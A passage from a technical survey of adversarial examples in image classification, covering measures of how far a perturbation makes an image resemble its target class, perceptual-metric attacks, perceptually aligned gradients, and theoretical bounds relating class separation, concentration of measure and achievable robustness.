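The simplest measure uses the straight line from the image x to a representative m of the target class. It is the fraction of that line that the perturbation δ covers:

$$t = \frac{\langle \delta,\, m-x\rangle}{\|m-x\|^2}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, so only the part of δ along the line affects t. The value of t is 0 if the perturbation is at right angles to the line, 1 if the part along the line reaches exactly to m, and negative if that part points away from m. The representative can be the mean of the target class or the target-class image nearest to x. Rescaling all pixel values leaves t unchanged, so t is easier to compare across datasets than the raw size of the perturbation.

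The fraction combines size and direction:

$$t = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|m-x\|}\cos\alpha,$$

where α is the angle between δ and the line to m. A perturbation a twentieth as long as the distance to m can't have a t above 0.05, even if it points straight at m. So if one dataset needs larger perturbations than another, relative to the distance between classes, its t will tend to be larger even when the perturbations point no more accurately at the target. Reporting cos α next to t separates the two effects. The cosine for pure random noise is typically around 1/√N in size, where N is the number of pixel values. That is 0.036 for MNIST and 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

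A positive t doesn't guarantee that the image ends up closer to m, because the perturbation also moves it sideways. Writing s for the relative size ‖δ‖/‖m − x‖, the new squared distance is

$$\|x+\delta-m\|^2 = \|x-m\|^2\,(1-2t+s^2),$$

so the image gets closer only if t is larger than s²/2.

Both choices of m have weaknesses. If a class has several clusters, its mean may not resemble any of the class's images. The nearest image is a real picture, but it depends on how many images the dataset contains, and it may be atypical or mislabeled.

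Pixel distance also doesn't account for shifts. If an image shows a white vertical line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, an L2 distance of 6.3. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5. By this measure, an all-black image resembles the original more than the image with the shifted line does.

### How a tilted boundary links size and resemblance

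For linear classifiers, one angle determines both the size of an adversarial perturbation and how much the resulting image resembles the target class. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. Its weight vector lies along the line joining the two class means. Any other linear classifier has a weight vector at some angle θ to that line, and Tanay and Griffin use θ to measure how strong that classifier's adversarial examples are.

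They derive it from mirror images. The mirror image of a class mean is its reflection in the decision boundary, which the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence. If i is the mean of the original class, j the mean of the target class and i′ the mirror image of i, the strength is

$$\arctan\frac{\|j-i'\|}{\|i-i'\|}.$$

The strength is 0 when the mirror image lands on the target mean, and it approaches 90 degrees when the mirror image barely differs from the original. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, the strength equals θ.

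The same geometry gives the minimal perturbation. Put x at its own class mean, with the other mean a distance D away, and let the boundary pass through the midpoint. The shortest way to a flat boundary runs along the weight vector, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves in a lemma. The midpoint is D/2 from x, and the part of that distance that lies along the weight vector is

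$$\|\delta\| = \frac{D}{2}\cos\theta.$$

The perturbation makes an angle θ with the line between the means, so its progress along that line is ‖δ‖ cos θ. Dividing by D gives

$$t = \frac{\cos^2\theta}{2}.$$

| Angle θ | Minimal size | t | Reduction in distance to the target mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5D | 0.5 | 50% |
| 45° | 0.354D | 0.25 | 21% |
| 60° | 0.25D | 0.125 | 10% |
| 80° | 0.087D | 0.015 | 1% |

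Tilting the boundary makes perturbations smaller and makes them resemble the target less. Resemblance falls faster than size because it depends on the square of the cosine. If the distance D between the classes doubles and θ stays the same, the minimal size doubles but t doesn't change. Reporting both minimal size and t when comparing datasets could therefore help to distinguish an effect of class distance from an effect of tilt.

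This example is only an illustration, since real images rarely equal their class mean and neural networks have curved boundaries. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) show that the size formula, (D/2)cos θ, also gives the average distance from the training images to a flat boundary when the two classes have equal numbers of images and the distances of misclassified images count as negative.

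The angle θ can vary widely on a single dataset. In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell MNIST 3s from 7s and varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting odd training examples. θ was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. In the illustration, this increase in θ would shrink the minimal perturbation from 0.50D to 0.06D and t from 0.50 to 0.008. As regularisation weakened, the weight vector went from looking like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7 to looking like random noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

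These results also bear on the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, who thought its perturbation for 3s and 7s had no recognisable connection with either digit. Tanay and Griffin disagree, because the classifier's weight vector is close to the difference between the two digits' mean images.

A boundary can tilt this far without losing much accuracy if the data barely vary in some direction. Tanay and Griffin give an example with bell-shaped data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 9 degrees to 81, changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. Datasets with many such directions allow more tilting. MNIST has many because the pixels at the edges of its images are nearly constant. Preprocessing can increase the tilt further. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every MNIST pixel to have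 the same variance, which greatly amplifies pixels that hardly vary, the angle rose to about 86 degrees even though test error was only 1.2%.

Small neural networks show a similar pattern. In 2018 Tanay and Griffin trained the same digit network twice, once with weak weight decay (a common form of regularisation) and once with strong. They then attacked both versions to make them classify each digit as the next one up. The strongly regularised network needed perturbations with larger L2 norms, and these perturbations made more visual sense. Its test error was also slightly lower, at 1.2% against 1.6%. But they found that weight decay helps less as networks become more non-linear, and they say that no single angle can describe a network's curved boundary.

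### Distances to the nearest real images

Another way to judge a perturbation is to compare its length with the distance to other images in the dataset. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use the ratio

$$\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\|x'-x_{nn}\|_2},$$

where x′ is the adversarial example and x_nn is its nearest neighbour in the training or test set, leaving out the original x. With PGD on CIFAR-10, the average ratio was 0.021 at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 0.039 at 4/255 and 0.075 at 8/255. The adversarial examples remained far closer to their originals than to any other image.

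The ratio limits how much an adversarial example can resemble its target class, but it doesn't measure that resemblance directly, because the neighbour may belong to any class, including the original one. At a ratio of 0.075, every other image in the dataset is at least 13 perturbation lengths from the adversarial example. The perturbation therefore brought the image at most 7% closer to any target-class image, and t towards such an image is at most 0.07.

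A version that does measure target resemblance divides the distance to the nearest target-class image after the attack by the same distance before it:

$$q = \frac{\min_{z \in T}\|x'-z\|_2}{\min_{z \in T}\|x-z\|_2},$$

with T the set of target-class images. Values below 1 mean that the image has moved closer. For a CIFAR-10 image with the average ratio at 8/255, q can't be lower than 0.93.

Both ratios depend on how the attack uses its budget. The ratio that Roth and colleagues report nearly doubles each time the budget doubles, as expected from an attack that uses most of its budget. Ratios computed for minimal perturbations would be better for comparing datasets than ratios computed at one fixed budget.

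### Perceptual and feature-space scores

Perceptual scores try to correct for pixel distance's blindness to shifts and meaning. One of the oldest is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = h(\mu_x,\mu_y)\; h(\sigma_x,\sigma_y)\; \frac{k+\sigma_{xy}}{k+\sigma_x\sigma_y}, \qquad h(a,b) = \frac{c+2ab}{c+a^2+b^2}.$$

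μ is the mean of a window, σ its standard deviation and σ_xy the covariance between the two windows. The function h is 1 when its two inputs are equal and smaller when they differ. The constants k and c prevent division by zero, and c can take different values for brightness and contrast. The final score is the average over all windows.

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, align the adversarial example with the original by shifting, rotating or warping it before computing SSIM, so that a slight change of viewpoint doesn't count as a large difference. On MNIST, FGSM images had smaller L∞ perturbations than images from an attack that moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, but they were less similar to the originals by this measure. FGSM alters almost the whole image, including the background, while the other attack concentrates its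 changes.

Their score measures how closely the adversarial example resembles the original image. A high score shows that the perturbation is hard to see, but it doesn't show whether the perturbation makes the image more like the target class. To measure that, one would compute the score between the adversarial example and a target-class image, then subtract the score between the original image and the same target-class image.

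Feature-space scores work the same way with a neural network's internal description of an image, φ(x), in place of the pixels. The usual similarity is the cosine between two descriptions, and the gain in resemblance is

$$G = \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(m)\big) - \cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(m)\big).$$

These features capture meaning much better than pixels do. Photographs of a frog facing left and a frog facing right can score as similar, even though they have little in common pixel by pixel.

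The features used to measure resemblance must not come from the classifier under attack, because a targeted attack works by pushing those features towards the target class, which makes a high score almost guaranteed. Roth and colleagues confirmed that adversarial perturbations move a network's features along the direction that separates the true label from the wrong one far more than random noise of about the same size does. Taking the features from a second network only partly solves the problem, because perturbations made for one network often fool others.

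Perceptual metrics can also be attacked directly. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested several on the NIGHTS dataset, in which people judged which of two images is more like a third. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, agreed with people 87.2% of the time, and DreamSim, a metric tuned on such judgements, agreed 96.2% of the time. When the attack could change the third image by up to 4/255 in L∞, agreement fell to 0.0% for CLIP and 0.5% for DreamSim. An adversarially trained version of CLIP agreed with people 92.3% of the time without an attack and 81.9% under attack.

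Another of their experiments shows how an attack can fake resemblance to a target. They perturbed sexually explicit photographs by up to 8/255 to move the images' CLIP features towards those of 16 harmless pictures. Before the attack, 0.2% of the explicit photographs had a harmless picture as their nearest neighbour in feature space. Afterwards, 89.0% did, though the perturbations were barely visible. With an adversarially trained CLIP, the share rose from 1.2% to 18.6%.

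An adversarially trained network is therefore a safer basis for a resemblance score, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a perceptual distance from such networks for this reason. But such networks can still fail: the adversarially trained CLIP that kept 81.9% on NIGHTS fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under the same L∞ budget on a second dataset, made of small distorted image patches. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

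### Perturbations that carry features of the target

Some perturbations visibly contain parts of the target class. The clearest cases are universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier on many images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with ordinary targeted ones, each made for a single image, on a ten-class version of ImageNet. When magnified, the universal patterns showed dog and cat heads, birds, and outlines of cars and trucks. Park and colleagues then cut random patches out of the patterns and tested each one alone. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target.

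The universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, as a real object would. But ordinary perturbations dropped to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.

Another experiment suggests that ordinary perturbations carry more information about the target class than universal ones do, although they resemble it less visibly. Park and colleagues assigned every training image a random label, added a perturbation targeting that label, and trained a new network on the results, so that only the perturbations connected the images to their labels. The new network correctly classified 74.5% of normal test images after learning from ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% after learning from universal ones. Ordinary perturbations thus contain a good deal of information that a network can use to identify real members of the target class but that people don't recognise,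 so a perturbation can score low for visible resemblance and still be related to its target.

The amount of this information depends on how many images each pattern has to work on. Accuracy was 57.1% for patterns made for two images, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. The variety of the images mattered less. Accuracy was 27.1% for patterns made for a single narrow subclass, 23.9% for a whole class and 23.2% for a random mixture.

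The target features in a perturbation may also depend on how different the source and target classes are. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) made perturbations that turn a whole ImageNet class into a chosen target, with no limit on size. They report that the target's features become more pronounced as the two classes look more different. This would be expected if an attack had to add more of the target's features when the source class lacked more of them. However, their evidence is a set of example images, and they did not numerically measure resemblance or the difference between classes. The perturbations might also have been larger for the more different pairs, which by itself would make the features easier to see.

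In a related experiment, Akhtar and colleagues measured the L2 size of the perturbation needed to convert 95% of one class into another. Turning airships into school buses took an average of 3,930 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and turning school buses into airships took 6,587. The distance between two class means is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the network's region for school buses is flat and spread out, while its region for airships is more compact, so airship images move together more easily.

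*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) finds that targeted attacks mostly add features of another class, while untargeted attacks usually weaken the features of the original. If an untargeted attack only blurs a car's wheels, t towards the class the network then predicts could be close to zero. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out that a car can become a plane in several ways, so attacks on different networks add different features, and a single representative m will miss some of them.

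### Standard and adversarially trained classifiers

The training method strongly affects target resemblance. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report that adjusting an image's pixels to raise the score of a target class generally produces a grainy version of the original with a standard network, but an image strikingly like the target class with an adversarially trained one. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur and colleagues also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. This suggests that the property comes from robustness in general, not adversarial training in particular.

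*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same contrast in face recognition, where the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. It also summarises a theoretical explanation from *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). Natural images occupy a small part of pixel space. If a classifier's output does not respond to changes that lead out of that part, its gradients have to point along the remaining changes, which make visual sense.

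Training a classifier so that its gradients point towards the target class can also make it more robust, so the link seems to hold in both directions. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) describes training the gradient for each target class to point along m − x, the same direction that t uses. For m, it tries the class mean, the nearest of a limited set of target-class images, and a single arbitrary image of the class. The tilted-boundary formula predicts the gain in robustness for linear classifiers, because turning the weight vector towards the target mean reduces θ and lengthens the minimal perturbation.

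Resemblance measured on a standard network may therefore reflect the network more than the dataset. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof that the gradients of standard classifiers can be altered arbitrarily without affecting their accuracy, and uses an adversarially trained classifier instead to steer images towards a class. Comparing t between the two kinds of network can also mislead, because t would quadruple if adversarial training made perturbations four times as large without changing their direction. Only a higher cosine would show that the perturbations pointed more accurately at the target.

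Even the most robust networks match natural images poorly by some measures. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. It compares the main directions in which those inputs vary with the main directions in which natural images vary. The match was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better than chance for the most robust ones. This needn't contradict the convincing pictures, because an attack that starts from a photograph follows a single path through pixel space, which may pass through recognisable images even if most of the inputs that the network assigns to the class are unrecognisable.

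## Theory of how class separation limits robustness

The size of a minimal perturbation depends on the data, the classifier and the training method. To isolate the effect of the data, theorists ask how robust the best possible classifier could be on a given distribution of images. Some proofs show that if the classes are far apart, there is a classifier that withstands large perturbations. Others show that small perturbations can change any classifier's label for most images. Both kinds of proof are correct, but they rest on incompatible assumptions about the data.

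### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues prove their separation theorem with a classifier that uses only distances. They assume that any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest member of each class and returns the nearest class. A class here means every possible image of that kind, including those nobody has collected.

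Take an image x from class A and a perturbed copy x′ less than r away. Since x belongs to A, the distance from x′ to A is also less than r. For any other class B, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x',B) \;\ge\; d(x,B) - d(x,x') \;>\; 2r - r \;=\; r.$$

So x′ is closer to A than to any other class, and the classifier labels it correctly. The argument works in any norm and for any number of classes. Setting x′ = x shows that the classifier also makes no mistakes on unperturbed images.

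Yang and colleagues also put the result in terms of smoothness. If the classifier's outputs are the distances divided by r, no output can change by more than 1/r per unit of perturbation. The correct class starts at 0 and the others at 2 or more, so a perturbation smaller than r can't close the gap. A network therefore needs outputs that change slowly near the data, and the closer the classes are, the more steeply its outputs have to change between them. (Label sharpness, the largest ratio of label difference to image distance, measures that steepness for a dataset.)

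### Distances between and within classes

In L∞, half the measured separation exceeds the usual budget on all four of the datasets that Yang and colleagues examined. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured L∞ distances for a slightly different set. It includes CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and STL10, which has larger photographs in ten classes. The distance between two classes is the distance between their closest training images:

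| Dataset | Closest two classes | Average over pairs of classes | Most distant two classes | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.927 | 0.988 | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | 0.309 | 0.412 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.067 | 0.371 | 0.561 | 95.5% |
| STL10 | 0.369 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 88.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.235 | 0.332 | 0.426 | 78.9% |

CIFAR-100 has the least room for perturbations, since half its separation is 0.034, barely above the common perturbation limit of 8/255 (0.031). But its average distance between classes is larger than CIFAR-10's, partly because each class has a tenth as many training images. A single separation figure is therefore a poor measure of how far apart most pairs of classes are.

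The last column gives the error rate of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image in L∞ distance. (The paper's table heads this column "accuracy", but its text treats the figures as error rates, and only that reading is plausible for CIFAR-100.) On CIFAR-10 the classifier does only slightly better than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time.

Park and colleagues conclude that class separation is not enough to make a classifier both accurate and robust. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors if the largest distance within any class is smaller than the smallest distance between classes. None of the five datasets meets this condition, since the largest distance within a class is 1.0 in all of them. They infer that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixel space of these datasets, but Yang and colleagues deny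 that it is inherent.

The within-class distances are weak evidence for this. Two images are 1.0 apart in L∞ if any pixel value is at its minimum in one and its maximum in the other, so almost any collection of full-contrast images would fail the condition. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because the rule needs only one close neighbour of the right class. The error rates are more informative. The separation theorem relies on distances to complete classes, and the collected images are evidently too sparse to represent them.

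### Pairing images that an attack can merge

The separation theorem doesn't apply to budgets above r or to classes that overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest possible error at any budget for two classes, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof.

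If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move both to their midpoint, and every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. If two classes have 100 images each, and at most 30 such pairs can be formed without using an image twice, every classifier makes at least 30 errors on the 200 images, an error rate of 15%. By a classical theorem about matchings, some classifier makes exactly 30 errors.

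For two equally common classes with distributions p₀ and p₁, the general formula is

$$R^*_\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - D_\epsilon(p_0,p_1)\big], \qquad D_\epsilon(p_0,p_1) = \min_{\text{pairings}} P\big(d(x,x') > 2\epsilon\big).$$

D is an optimal-transport cost, equal to the smallest fraction of probability mass that must move more than 2ε to turn one distribution into the other. If the classes are 2r apart and ε is below r, all the mass must move more than 2ε. D is then 1 and the lowest possible error is 0, which agrees with the separation theorem.

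A few bad images can change the separation a lot but hardly affect this formula. The three SVHN examples that Yang and colleagues removed would cause at most three errors among 73,257 images, or 0.004%.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound from 2,000 training images in each of two classes per dataset: 3s and 7s from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. In L∞, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey. For CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, over six times 8/255. These results probably understate the lowest possible error on new images, because the best classifier for a small sample can exploit gaps between the classes that arise by chance.

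In L2, CIFAR-10 needed a much larger budget than MNIST or Fashion-MNIST before the lowest possible error reached 50%, partly because its images have more pixel values. The order was reversed for adversarial training, which stopped working at budgets above 1.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

### Two Gaussian classes

For two bell-shaped classes, the lowest possible error has a simple formula. Let the class means be at μ and −μ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every image by ε straight towards the other class. This leaves two Gaussian classes with means closer together, and the best boundary is still the flat one midway between them. For an L2 budget below ‖μ‖, the lowest possible error is therefore

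$$R^*_\epsilon = Q\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. At larger budgets it is 50%.

| L2 budget | Lowest error, ‖μ‖ = 2σ | Lowest error, ‖μ‖ = 4σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| σ | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 2σ | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 50% | 15.9% |

When the distance between the class means doubles, the perturbation budget needed to raise the error to 15.9% triples from σ to 3σ. For data like these, greater distance between classes increases the attainable robustness.

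In L∞, the result also depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the pixel values. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the attacker can erase the class difference in every pixel value where the mean is no larger than the budget. Suppose ‖μ‖ is 2σ and the image has 3,072 pixel values. If the difference is spread evenly, each pixel value has a mean of 0.036σ, so a budget of 0.036σ makes the classes identical. If the whole difference is in one pixel value, the attacker needs a budget of 2σ, about 55 times as large, even though the L2 distance between the means is the same.

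Gaussian classes show that the distance between classes in a sample can overstate how robust a classifier can be. With 3,072 pixel values and ‖μ‖ = 2σ, two images from different classes are typically about 78σ apart, because their noise differs in every direction. Even the closest pair among tens of thousands of images would be roughly 70σ apart. If the separation theorem applied, it would guarantee a classifier robust to perturbations of up to half that distance, or 35σ. It doesn't apply because the two distributions overlap, although the overlap isn't visible in the sample. With a perturbation budget of only 2σ, no classifier can beat guessing on new images.

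Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions. They argue that similar images with different labels must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. This inference would fail in the Gaussian example, because test images would be just as far from the training images. The example is extreme, since natural photographs don't have independent noise in every pixel, but it shows that a large measured separation can't by itself establish that new images can be classified robustly.

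### When small perturbations are unavoidable

The proofs that small perturbations are unavoidable mostly rely on concentration of measure. In some high-dimensional distributions, expanding any set of modest probability by a small distance makes it contain nearly all of the probability. For a standard Gaussian, if a set has probability Φ(a), the points within η of it have probability at least Φ(a + η), where Φ(x) is the probability that a one-dimensional standard normal variable is below x.

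Suppose a classifier gets 1% of such points wrong, so that a is −2.33. At least 99% of all points then lie within a distance of 4.65 of a misclassified point. In 3,072 dimensions a typical point has length 55, so a perturbation of about 8% of that length is enough to move nearly every point to a misclassified one. This percentage shrinks as the dimension grows.

Pydi and Jog list distributions for which researchers have proved results of this kind, including uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and on binary strings. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the approach with optimal transport, using the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

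The argument assumes that the classifier makes some errors, which is realistic, and that the data are concentrated, which is much less certain. A distribution can't be both separated and concentrated at the same scale. If two equally common classes are 2r apart, expanding one of them by less than 2r takes in no images from the other, so the expanded set still has probability 50%. The measured separations suggest that the standard datasets are not concentrated at the usual budgets, though the caveat from the Gaussian example applies. Experiments on image resolution test the concentration assumption more directly.

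#### Smooth generative models

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g turns a random Gaussian vector z, the latent vector, into an image g(z). They also assume that the generator is smooth, so a small change in z makes only a small change in the image. If moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, and no class has more than half the probability, then

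$$P(\text{minimal perturbation} \le \eta) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L the right-hand side is 0.83, so for any classifier, at least 83% of images have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 2L. If images are scaled to have the same average length as latent vectors, that length is about √d, where d is the number of latent dimensions. For L = 1 and d = 100, 2L is about a fifth of the length of a typical image.

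The bound on the average perturbation falls slowly as the number of classes grows. Going from 10 equally common classes to 1,000 lowers it by a little under a quarter.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the smoothness of generators trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their estimates imply that at least a quarter of SVHN images have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 36% of the average image norm. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 10%. At the same quartile, the perturbations they found for actual networks were 0.4% to 1.4% on SVHN and about 0.02% on CIFAR-10, or 0.2% with adversarial training. The theoretical limits are at least 25 times as large, so they don't explain why real perturbations are so small.

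Natural images probably don't meet the smoothness assumption across class boundaries. If the classes are separated, the generator's output has to jump when z crosses from one class to another. The theorem still applies when there is a jump, but its upper bound on the perturbation's size is then at least as large as the jump. Fawzi and colleagues note that a model with a different generating function for each class counts as non-smooth.

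The limit on robustness also depends on the shape of the classes in latent space, and it is highest when a flat boundary divides the space. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with a checkerboard in which each class occupies many separate cells. In 100 dimensions, moving z by 0.05 can change the label of at least 99.4% of points on the checkerboard, compared with 4% when a flat boundary separates two classes.

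#### The space of all possible images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make no assumption about how images arise. They count every possible n-by-n image equally and consider any class that contains at most half of them. For images with h colour channels and b bits per value, they prove that less than a share 2e^(−c²/2) of such a class can withstand an L2 perturbation of size

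$$c + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}.$$

With c = 3, that share is 2.2%. The perturbation size is 3.2 for an 8-bit greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and 6.0 for a colour image of 224 by 224. Spread evenly across the image, a perturbation of this size changes each pixel value by about 29 brightness steps in the small image and 4 in the large one.

The theorem holds for every classifier, but it concerns images that few people would want to classify, because almost all possible images look like static. Most inputs that a classifier labels "cat" could also be static, and every real photograph of a cat could be among the 2.2% that are robust.

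Dai and Gifford also apply their bounds to people. If someone labels images on a screen and leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they are meaningless, most of the labelled images must be a small perturbation away from an unlabelled one. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, which convey an object by changing only a small share of the pixels. A perturbation that is small by this theory can therefore still be easy to see.

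#### Classes that meet at a boundary

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study data that fill the whole input space, with no gap between the classes. The probability of each label varies smoothly from point to point. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the lowest possible error without an attack. Up to a factor of two, the difference is the classifier's excess error without an attack plus the probability that an input lies within the attack's reach of a differently labelled region.

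More training data can remove the excess error that comes from estimating the boundary, but some excess error remains even when the distribution is known exactly. Where a narrow strip of one class runs through another, a classifier can ignore the strip and mislabel the inputs inside it, or follow it and leave the inputs near its edges vulnerable to small perturbations. In the worst case, the remaining error grows in proportion to the perturbation budget r if ambiguous inputs are rare enough, and like a fractional power of r if they are more common. With one moderate choice of smoothness and ambiguity, it grows like r^0.75, so halving r reduces it by only about 40%.

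These limits apply only when the classes touch. If the classes are separated, a boundary can run through the empty space between them, and a classifier can resist any perturbation smaller than r without losing accuracy, where r is half the smallest distance between classes.

### Why trained classifiers fall short of the limit

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained failed at budgets well inside r. The table below gives robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, which may miss some adversarial examples. The last column is the best result from several robust training methods:

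| Dataset | r divided by budget | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, under attack | Best robust training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 82.3% |
| MNIST (smaller network) | 3.7 | 99.2% | 59.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 95.9% | 2.7% | 63.2% |

Accuracy under attack doesn't fall from the top row to the bottom in either column, as it would if separation predicted robustness. Restricted ImageNet has by far the most separation relative to its perturbation budget, but its ordinary network classified only 7.9% of attacked images correctly. SVHN has the same budget and image format as CIFAR-10 and less than half the separation, yet its networks were more robust. The choice of network also matters, since a larger one raised the ordinary MNIST result from 59.8% to 86.0%. Four datasets that differ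 in many ways can't rule out an effect of separation, but other factors outweighed it here.

Ordinary training doesn't produce the slowly changing outputs that the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues searched near each CIFAR-10 test image for the steepest change in the network's output per unit of L∞ perturbation. The average was 426 after ordinary training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after a variant of adversarial training that penalises such changes.

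Robustness on the training images also often fails to carry over to new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for every robust method tested and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%.

Learning a robust boundary can also take far more data than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers when some flat boundary separates the classes and stays at least r from all the data. With n training examples in d dimensions, a standard method reaches an ordinary error of order 1/n. But for every learning method, there is some dataset of this kind on which the error under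 attacks of size r is at least of order d/n. This is larger by a factor of order d, which can be in the thousands for images.

The difference disappears when a flat boundary can stay r + γ away from all the data. For this case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a method whose error at budget r is of order 1/(γ²n), regardless of the dimension. So, at least in the linear case, greater separation can make robust classifiers easier to learn as well as allowing them to exist.

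Small adversarial perturbations can arise even without training data. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in a convolutional network with random weights, one step along the gradient changes the label of a given input x with a probability of at least 95%. The step's L2 length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. As d grows, the network's output and gradient both stay roughly constant in size, so a step of constant length is enough even though ‖x‖ grows in proportion to √d.

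The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't grow too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU. The comparison with ‖x‖ also requires most pixel values to be well away from zero, which is not true of MNIST's black backgrounds. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, and training could in principle remove these perturbations. But it shows that before training, a network can have a decision boundary very close to its inputs, however far apart the classes are.

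*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether a small perturbation exists from whether an attack can reach it. Similarly, in training, gradient descent may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. For classes made of several clusters, it has been proved that gradient descent can settle on a much less robust classifier.

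## Theory of classes made of several clusters

A class made of several clusters can be easy to attack even when every cluster lies far from the other class. A classifier can label all the clusters correctly by adding up evidence for each one, and an attacker can then flip the label by slightly changing every piece of evidence at once. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary training produces this kind of classifier on one type of clustered data, even though a much more robust classifier exists.

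### An illustration with a linear classifier

A simplified case shows where the weakness comes from. It is only an illustration, since the classifier is linear and chosen by hand. Take k clusters, half of them in each of two classes. Their centres μ₁, …, μ_k are at right angles to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of pixel values. The classifier adds up the centres of one class, subtracts the centres of the other, and goes by the sign of w·x:

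$$w = \sum_{j \in \text{class } +} \mu_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{class } -} \mu_j.$$

At any centre of the positive class, w·x equals d, because that centre contributes d and all the others contribute nothing. At any negative centre it equals −d. So the classifier gets every centre right, however many there are. The length of w is √(kd), and the distance from a centre to the flat boundary is

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

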